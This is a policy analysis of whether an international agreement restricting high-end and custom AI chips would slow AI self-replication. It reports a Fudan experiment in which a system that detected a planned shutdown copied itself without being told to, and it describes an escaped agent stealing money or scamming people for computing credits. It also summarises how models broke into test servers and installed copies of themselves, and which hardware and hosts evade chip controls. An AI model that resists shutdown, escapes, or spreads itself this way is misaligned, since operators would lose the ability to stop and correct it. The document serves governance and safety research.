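# Restricting High-End and Custom AI Chips by International Agreement to Slow AI Self-Replication

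## The proposal and the argument behind it

Several proposals for slowing dangerous AI would have governments worldwide agree to limit the making and holding of high-end AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI models. The limits would cover both the chips that firms such as Nvidia sell on the market and custom chips, which a company designs for its own use and orders from a factory. The main purpose of these proposals is to stop anyone from building AI systems far more capable than today's. The same limits might also slow self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other hardware without human help.

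An operator can stop a misbehaving program by switching off the machine it runs on, but self-replication weakens this remedy with every copy that runs elsewhere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a hypothetical AI agent that escapes, steals money online much as North Korea has done, and copies itself across scattered data centres. They think one powerful system of this kind might be impossible to bring back under control. The case for restricting chips starts from the fact that any such agent would need hardware to run on.

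### Models, chips and factories

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by running very large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights a little each time. Inference is using the finished model to compute an output, such as the next word of a sentence, from an input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One training run takes far more computing than one answer from the finished model, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that inference already took up most of the world's AI computing because so many people use the models.

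An AI system can copy itself without further training. The copy needs the weights, the software that runs them, and a host, meaning a machine or group of linked machines that can run it.

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are much faster because they were built to draw images, which requires doing similar arithmetic many times in parallel. Researchers adopted GPUs for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) are more specialized than GPUs, with each designed for one kind of work, in this case AI. Google's Tensor Processing Units are a well-known example. The term "AI chip" covers both GPUs and these ASICs.

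Many of the firms that design these chips do not make them. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, which is a chip factory (fab) that makes other firms' designs. The same foundry can make GPUs for Nvidia and custom chips for a company that has never sold a chip, so an agreement on AI chips has to cover factory orders as well as sales. It may also have to cover memory. A processor can work only as fast as its memory delivers data, so most high-end AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two or three companies dominate the HBM supply, according to *Article VI* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

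### Why control chips and not models

Although the concern is about AI models, the proposals restrict chips, which Sastry and colleagues consider easier to target for four reasons. Large AI workloads are detectable because they often take thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Finally, a handful of firms control the supply, with the Taiwanese foundry TSMC making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

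Computing power rates high on all four counts in their comparison. A trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, and once it is online there is little left to control, because copying a file takes almost no effort and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. They recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, and want states to keep reliable track of where the chips are and stop smugglers from moving them.

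Only large installations are easy to detect, though. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little computing power, which makes it extremely difficult to find the computers it is running on. They took this as a reason to regulate the development of models rather than rely on rules about their use, and they advised leaving small-scale computing out of the controls. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues instead that current large models are so expensive to store and run that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The two judgements may conflict less than they seem to, since one is about finding a single copy and the other is about noticing a spreading population of large models.

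### Copying is not self-improvement

Two different things can go by the name of AI "reproducing", and they put very different demands on hardware.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, defines self-replication as an agent acquiring new computing power and deploying copies of itself there, which then repeat the process without human oversight. In the paper's experiments, open-weight models completed this whole cycle on vulnerable servers. Hintze points out that a copied weight file is an exact copy, so selection has no variation to work on and a model that spreads this way does not evolve. Hintze also tested ways of reproducing that do allow variation, in which a model writes the program that trains its offspring or teaches a child model from its own output. These methods take far more resources than copying a file. Teaching even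 one of the smallest real language models took billions of tokens (the word fragments that such models process) and days of GPU time.

Self-replication differs from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better successor, that successor builds a better one again, and abilities rise with each generation. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully automated version an "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and 10,000 copies of it design the next generation. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Copying supplies the researchers in this scenario, but the danger comes from the successor, which someone must train, with current methods, on thousands of chips working together. A system that only copies itself doesn't need this training, and its copies can run on separate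 machines in separate countries.

Existing proposals mainly address the training of more capable models, whether people or AIs design them. The fullest draft treaty comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict some AI research. The agreement is meant to stop superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and is not intended to stop replication.

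The draft's thresholds follow from that purpose. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, and people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues say their framework concentrates on training. If someone had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, they write, governments would also need more invasive controls on inference.

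Other proposals also focus mainly on training. Several of the mechanisms in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make training above a set threshold physically or cryptographically infeasible, although some would also prevent finished models from running outside authorised environments. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis distinguish between the capacity to restrict training and the capacity to restrict inference, and note that governance would have to focus on inference if dangerous systems already existed. One plan they outline, the Chip Production Moratorium, would pause the production of new AI chips worldwide. Of these proposals, it comes closest to a measure against replication, because it would limit the supply of new chips for running models as well as for training them.

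### The argument in five premises

Nobody can simply assume, then, that an agreement against large training runs would also hold back copying. The case that it would, or that a modified version would, comes down to five premises:

1. Every running copy of an AI system needs hardware.
2. Negotiators can define the hardware that matters and tell it apart from ordinary electronics.
3. States can limit the production of that hardware.
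4. Authorities can find and control the hardware that already exists.
5. Enough states take part.

Therefore an agreement to restrict high-end AI chips would materially slow AI self-replication.

"Slow" means that replication would be slower than it would be without an agreement. The conclusion would be true if copies spread later, in smaller numbers, or on much worse machines, even if replication never stopped.

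The first premise is that the world's hardware limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. The case for restricting chips depends on this premise. Weight files are easy to copy, and little limits how many can be stored, but a file does nothing until a processor runs it, and processing capacity used for one job is unavailable for another. Hintze compares such systems with viruses, which count as replicators although they depend on a host for their building blocks and their whole machinery of reproduction.

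A workable rule has to exempt the processors in phones, laptops and cars, because nobody wants inspectors for all of them. The second premise provides the dividing line. MIRI chose its thresholds to exclude most household and personal use, and puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an H100 costs around $30,000 and has cooling and power needs that suit it to a data centre, so tracking such chips would have few side effects. For replication, the line has to be where machines become able to host a copy worth worrying about. If it is too high, copies can run legally below it, and if it is too low, the agreement becomes a licensing system for computers in general. A definition that listed only the products on sale would also miss custom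 chips. Barnett and colleagues include fab inspections among their possible measures, for example to verify that a fab makes only authorised designs, and such a rule could cover custom chips as well as GPUs.

Premises three and four concern the flow of new chips and the stock of old ones. If authorities tracked down every existing chip but left the fabs alone, new production would soon outpace their work. Barnett and colleagues, writing in 2025, cited forecasts that AI computing would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Closing the fabs but ignoring installed chips would also leave a gap, and a larger one for replication than for training. Barnett and colleagues describe controls on existing chips as a helpful extension of their moratorium that may not be necessary, since the hardware for dangerous AI may not yet exist. That reasoning works for models that nobody can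 train yet, but the argument about replication needs those controls as a premise, because a model that already runs on today's chips has the hardware it needs to replicate.

The fifth premise is included because chips are easier to keep inside borders than models are. A government can order cloud companies under its jurisdiction to refuse a customer, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies jurisdiction as the main limitation of such controls: customers can move to providers in less regulated places, and the controls don't reach chips on an owner's own premises. A replicating system could in principle also move, by sending its weights across the border as data and running on chips already there.

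Every premise except the first can hold partly, and the shortfalls compound. In an invented example, the definition covers 90 per cent of the hardware that could host a copy, 90 per cent of that hardware is in participating states, and inspectors find 90 per cent of what is there. The agreement then controls 73 per cent of the possible hosts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and leaves 27 per cent outside, before counting any new production. A system able to choose its hosts would go to the 27 per cent, so how much the agreement slowed it would depend on how many copies fit there.

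## How much hardware one copy of an AI system needs

The first premise, that every running copy of an AI system needs hardware, is hard to deny. But it supports the argument only if a copy worth worrying about needs more hardware than the household computers that an agreement would exempt.

### Memory

A computer that runs a model normally holds all of the weights in memory, close to the processor. A rule of thumb gives the amount:

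memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits (2 bytes), but anyone who has the file can round the numbers to 8 bits (1 byte) or 4 bits (half a byte). Rounding shrinks the file and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Working memory holds the model's intermediate results for the text it has handled so far, so it grows as a conversation or task gets longer.

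A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB for its weights at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version, with about 10 GB left for working memory. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind 2026, *Alert*), so its weights take up 744 GB at 8 bits. An H100 chip holds 80 GB, so the weights alone require ten of them.

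The same multiplication gives the memory for the weights alone at four sizes of model that researchers have used in replication experiments:

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

Real file sizes are close to these figures but don't match them exactly. The 122-billion-parameter model in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* took up about 119 GB, close to the 8-bit figure. FINAL-Bench, a group that shares compressed models online, offers a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 with 25.2 billion parameters. The file is 17 GB, while the rule gives 12.6 GB, because files of this type keep some weights at higher precision. With the same overhead, a 27-billion-parameter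 model would take about 18 GB, which would still fit on the 24 GB card but leave less room for working memory.

That room matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because setting up a copy is a long job with many commands and a lot of output to read. When Palisade's agents failed late in the process, the usual causes were a transfer that timed out or a text history that grew too long for the model to take in. Palisade split the work between two agents partly so that the second could start with a fresh history. A machine that can barely hold the weights may answer questions well but still be poorly suited to this work.

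### Speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read from memory every weight that takes part in the calculation. When the machine serves a single user, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the memory sets a ceiling on speed:

highest speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. A fast gaming card reads roughly 1,000 GB a second. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model has 13.5 GB of weights, which the card can read about 74 times a second. Each token requires reading all the weights once, so the card can produce at most about 74 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. An ordinary desktop processor whose memory delivers 50 GB a second could produce fewer than four. Actual speeds are lower than these maximums, sometimes much lower.

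The rule applies when a processor serves one user at a time. A data-centre chip can serve many users because, once it has fetched a weight, it can use that weight for many conversations together. A self-replicating AI system can therefore have more running agents than copies of its weights. One copy on a good server can run dozens of agents, each with its own task, if there is enough working memory for all of them, so one hidden data-centre server could matter more than many hidden laptops.

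Some models need a lot of memory but relatively little bandwidth. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads only those in use, so speed depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

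The Gemma model that FINAL-Bench compressed works this way, using about 4 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the computer reads 2 GB from memory per token, compared with 12.6 GB for a dense model of the same size. The desktop with 50 GB a second of memory bandwidth could then generate at most 25 tokens a second, up from four. FINAL-Bench's public demonstration runs the model on an ordinary processor without a GPU. High-end AI chips owe much of their advantage in inference to fast memory, and this design narrows that advantage over ordinary computers, whose memory is slow but cheap to buy in quantity.

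### Whose hardware a copy uses

A replicating system can get its hardware in three ways, and a restriction on chips would affect each of them differently.

An AI system can copy its weights to hijacked machines. The hardware then costs it nothing, but it has to find machines that are poorly secured and have enough memory. The Palisade researchers note that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and they think finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A copy on a hijacked machine lasts until the owner notices it and wipes the machine.

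An AI system can also run its weights on rented machines. According to Palisade, renting a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, from a cloud company cost $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026, and renting a pair of H100s cost $5 to $8. At those prices, running a 27-billion-parameter copy on one A100 costs about $9,000 to $17,500 a year, so each new copy has to bring in $24 to $48 a day. The system doesn't have to break into other people's computers, but it needs an income and an account that the cloud company will accept. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers who mention that a model could scam people for computing credits. Rented chips are in data centres, where they would be easiest to find when enforcing an agreement.

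The third way is to carry no weights. An agent consists of a model and a fairly small program that passes the model its task and carries out the commands the model writes. The program can run on nearly any computer and send its requests to a model in a company's data centre. This requires an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to the company. Criminals already buy stolen keys from one another, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Such an agent could put copies of its program on thousands of weak machines, and the company would unknowingly run the model for all of them.

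Whether copying an agent without its model's weights counts as self-replication depends on the definition. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, require a copy that can survive without the original. They mainly tested open-weight models because if OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, every agent that relied on it would stop. An agent without weights is easy to spread, but the company running the model can easily stop it if it notices. Chip restrictions would hardly affect such an agent, since the chips it uses belong to a lawful service that most proposals would allow to continue.

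A threat analyst told Axios that attackers can now download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and run it locally instead of paying for stolen keys. By the arithmetic above, this would take about ten H100s, or five if they compress the weights to 4 bits, not counting working memory. An organised group could rent that much hardware, but a hijacked home computer has far less.

### Copying onto a machine that is already open

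The earliest full demonstrations of self-replication did not require AI systems to break into another machine. In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported on 32 AI systems, each combining a different language model with the same agent program, which let the model type commands. The researchers gave each system access to a second, virtual machine with only basic software and told the system to replicate itself there, without explaining how. A trial succeeded if the copied model and agent program were both running at the end and answered queries.

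Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 showed that they could copy themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10 per cent of its trials. The success rate was 70 per cent at 123 billion parameters. No model below a certain score on a general ability test succeeded, which suggests that the skill comes with general competence and needs no special training. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to.

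At about the same time, Black, Cooper Stickland and other British researchers gave a more reassuring assessment of stronger models. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a secured system, installing them on new hardware and keeping them running there. The frontier models of early 2025 passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly, but the researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

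The Fudan and RepliBench results are compatible because the tests covered different tasks. Fudan's systems began with access to an unguarded machine and only had to install themselves. RepliBench included the harder steps before and after installation, but as separate exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute explains that a model that fails some of these exercises probably can't replicate on its own, and that even one that passes them all might not manage the whole chain. RepliBench's results are now mostly of historical interest, because the Palisade paper reports that success on the institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The paper also reports that the institute saw no model attempt replication spontaneously.

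### Copying onto other people's servers

Palisade added the break-in and ran the whole sequence more than a thousand times. In most runs, the researchers set up two isolated environments on a GPU server, one holding the agent and the other a target with a deliberate security weakness. They told the agent to get into the target, copy everything it needed and start a working copy there. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not, because their developers keep the weights private, so these two models installed the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead.

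The paper's headline rates leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. Counting the refusals as failures makes a large difference for some models:

| Model doing the work | Hardware for the installed copy | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s | 19% | 7% |
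| GPT-5.4 (installing Qwen) | two H100s | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (installing Qwen) | two H100s | 81% | 72% |

The rows for the small models are the most relevant to hardware needs. The 27-billion-parameter model, running on a single older chip, did better than a model more than four times its size. The larger model used a different agent program, so the comparison isn't clean, but another pair of models shows a similar pattern. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never completed a copy in 26 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters and on the same chip, completed four in 31. A better model made the task possible on hardware that had not been enough before.

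Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considers the speed of improvement the new element in Palisade's work. The scores of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. These scores measure how well the models install software on a machine they have broken into. Opus 4.6 did not copy its own weights. To replicate, it would first have to get them out of Anthropic and then find hosts big enough for them. The Palisade researchers name both as extra barriers for a rogue frontier system, and they expect the most capable models to need substantially more hardware than the Qwen models did.

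The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from different cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a single A100 or H100, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. The run showed that such a chain is possible, but it didn't measure how often one would succeed. In repeated laboratory trials with the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate, again excluding refusals, fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

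Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, gave the Guardian several reasons for calm. He thinks Palisade's result is probably the first of its kind, but notes that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades. The researchers had planted the weaknesses that the models found, and he compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. He also thinks the models' size would give them away, since a replicator would have to send about 100 GB over the network each time it took over another machine.

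Palisade concedes much of this. Each target had one easy weakness and none of the defences that companies normally add, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The models were also following explicit instructions, so the success rates don't show what they would do unprompted. These limits apply much more to the break-in than to the installation, which is the step that matters for hardware. A model that gets in another way, or is let in by a criminal, still needs a machine with enough memory. In these experiments, one data-centre chip was enough.

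The objection about size is weaker than it was when only large models could self-replicate. The 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 to 18 GB, not 100 GB. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from machine to machine. Many legitimate users download models from the site every day, and large downloads and busy GPUs are normal on the servers that make the best hosts. Palisade adds that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly's point is stronger for machines outside data centres. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending 119 GB would take about 13 hours, and sending 13.5 GB about an hour and a half.

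Palisade infers that its two smaller successful models would fit on a gaming card, though it never ran any of its models on one. Both have fewer than 40 billion parameters, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, treats as the limit for current consumer cards. Memory calculations support the inference, but the models would have to run in compressed form and with less working memory. The experiments do not show how much of the 33 per cent success rate would remain under those conditions.

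### Copying onto cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported experiments on much weaker machines, including smart-home devices and other everyday hardware, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They think small models may be only months away from being able to spread slowly across such devices, with the number of copies doubling over days.

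The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists Apple computers, ordinary server processors, a Google TPU, an AMD data-centre chip and a PC with a gaming card among the types tested. If a model this small can adapt AI software to different hardware by itself, an agreement can't rely on that software being too hard to move off Nvidia's data-centre chips.

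In another experiment, they ran the Gemma model on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little for the model, so they split the model across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 20-word sentence would take more than a minute. Tom's Hardware points out that it helped a good deal to have the boxes on one local network. Boxes scattered across the internet would wait longer for each other's results.

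For the replication test, the researchers simulated eight Android devices on Google's cloud instead of using the boxes. They deliberately left the devices open and placed an agent on the network. Using GLM-5.2 as its model, the agent spread to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because, with 744 billion parameters, it was far too large for the devices. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each of them. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

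GLM-5.2 could replicate but was too large to fit on the devices, and the smaller models that did fit were unable to replicate. Tom's Hardware makes this its main criticism, which is fair. In the three-way division above, GLM-5.2 in this test resembled an agent without weights, because switching off its server would have ended the spread, since the small models left behind could not have continued it.

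Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that other experts who spoke to Reuters disagreed about how much to worry. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research technically interesting but somewhat overstated, and did not see a model running on cheap TV boxes as a major threat in itself. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought recent progress made the risk worth studying, but regarded the scenario as possible and its likelihood as unknown. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned. He expected a system to be considerably harder to stop if it found its own ways into devices and did not depend on a central service.

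The hardware estimates support Martin's view. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a network as large as Kimwolf, with more than two million hijacked devices, could host about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, one for every 15 devices. Together, the copies would do the work of roughly 40 H100s, two and a half times the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would monitor. At the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a model on one new host would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take 6,300 years of agent time, though the calendar time would be far shorter because many agents would share the work. Defenders would also have time to act. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports the researchers' example of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, where internet providers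 that quarantined infected homes cleared 92 per cent of infections within 14 days.

The most consequential claim in Anthropic's post is Zhou and Freeman's forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. When the post appeared, less than three months before that date, no model of this size had passed their test. These models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. The forecast extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, so it assumes that skill at replication will improve at the same pace. The Fudan results give some support to that assumption, since replication appeared only above a certain level of general ability, but they come from much older models and an easier task.

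If the forecast proves right, the TV boxes will be among the least attractive hosts. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 15 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card. At 0.39 tokens a second, Anthropic's estimate of 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model means 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work for each new host. A gaming card producing 50 tokens a second, a tenth of its theoretical ceiling for that model, would do the same work in 33 to 70 minutes.

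## Which chips would count as high-end

The second premise is that negotiators can define the hardware that matters and tell it apart from ordinary electronics. A gaming card that can set up a new copy in about an hour is hard to fit with that premise. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, and their draft treaty's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that was made for another purpose but works well for AI. Negotiators would therefore have to set a numerical threshold, and which chips it covers would depend heavily on what it measures.

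### What a rule can measure

A rule can classify chips by operations per second, which measure how fast a chip does arithmetic and largely determine how long a training run takes. It can also use a chip's memory size and bandwidth, or the speed at which chips exchange data, which matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on the same model. Alternatively, it can use the total operations per second of a whole cluster instead of rating each chip.

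Scher and colleagues chose total operations per second across a cluster as their measure. They acknowledge that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, are important in training, but consider them less important than speed. That ranking makes sense for training, but memory matters more for hosting a copy, because a machine with too little memory can't run the model at all without sharing the work with other machines, whereas slow arithmetic only makes the model run slowly.

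### The export-control score

The most developed rule of this kind is American. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, has required licences for exporting certain AI chips. The controls apply to sales and transfers, so nobody in the United States needs permission to own such a chip. The text of the chip entry, numbered 3A090, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and it gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

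TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score at either length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

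A chip falls into the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each score below 4,800, and the buyer could link them together. A less strict category covers chips with lower scores or densities.

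These thresholds still matter, although the licensing rules around them keep changing. The 2025 text required a licence to export the strongest chips anywhere in the world. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 replaced that requirement with narrower ones. These still apply to the chips in entry 3A090.

TPP does not account for memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives Nvidia's H200 a TPP of 15,832, practically the same as the H100's 15,840, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. A rule based on TPP alone would treat the two chips the same, although the H200 can hold a model about three-quarters larger.

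Other US rules do take account of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made some exports to China possible for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that bandwidth matters to regulators because it allows larger models to be trained and helps with memory-intensive designs such as mixture-of-experts. Exporters must also report how much memory is packaged with the chip, but the rule doesn't limit the amount. Entry 3A090 separately covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold without a processor.

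### Four processors and one formula

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which is 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the threshold.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, is slightly over the line. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations a second, but this figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the numbers because they are zero. The Bureau counts only speeds without this shortcut, which halves the figure to about 660 trillion. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 5,285.

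A desktop computer with a large shared memory scores far lower. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory, shared by the main processor and the graphics processor. Apple doesn't publish an operations figure for the M3 Ultra chip inside, but outside estimates put its graphics processor at about 28 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, which gives a TPP of about 900. The chip's separate AI unit might raise the total to 1,500.

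| Processor | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 1 | 80 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 0.30 | 24 GB |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 900 to 1,500 | 0.06 to 0.09 | up to 512 GB |

By this score the Mac is the weakest machine in the table, but it is the only one that can hold GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the copying in Anthropic's test. At 4 bits each, the weights would leave 140 GB for working memory and everything else on the computer. The Mac would run the model, though much more slowly than a group of H100s.

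The RTX 4090D shows how a manufacturer can adjust a product to a threshold. Nvidia released it for the Chinese market at the end of 2023, after the RTX 4090 came under the controls. It has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which brings its TPP down to 4,708, just under the threshold. Its memory is the same size and speed, so it can hold the same models and has the same maximum speed for a single user.

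The 4090D would have been restricted under the density test if Nvidia had sold it for data centres. The chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is 7.7, well above the 5.92 threshold. But the entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. This exemption covers ordinary gaming cards, but it also makes a chip's legal status depend partly on how the company advertises it.

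Nvidia had responded similarly to the first version of the controls, in 2022. That version included a test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then rewrote the chip entry. An international agreement would face the same problem, and many governments might have to approve each correction. To avoid that delay, the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the cluster limit immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, the United States and China, the first members of its executive council, would have to agree.

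### The limit on clusters

The draft also makes small redesigns less rewarding, because it adds up the scores of all the chips in a cluster. Its limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or a total TPP of 253,440. An owner could stay below that with 47 RTX 4090s, or with 53 of the 4090D, which is 11 per cent slower but still counts toward the limit.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data a second, or if they work on a task together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose the 25-gigabit figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would be covered, but two would not, because the rule applies only above 16.

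The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, and bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do a little illegal training, but building a forbidden model would be impractically slow.

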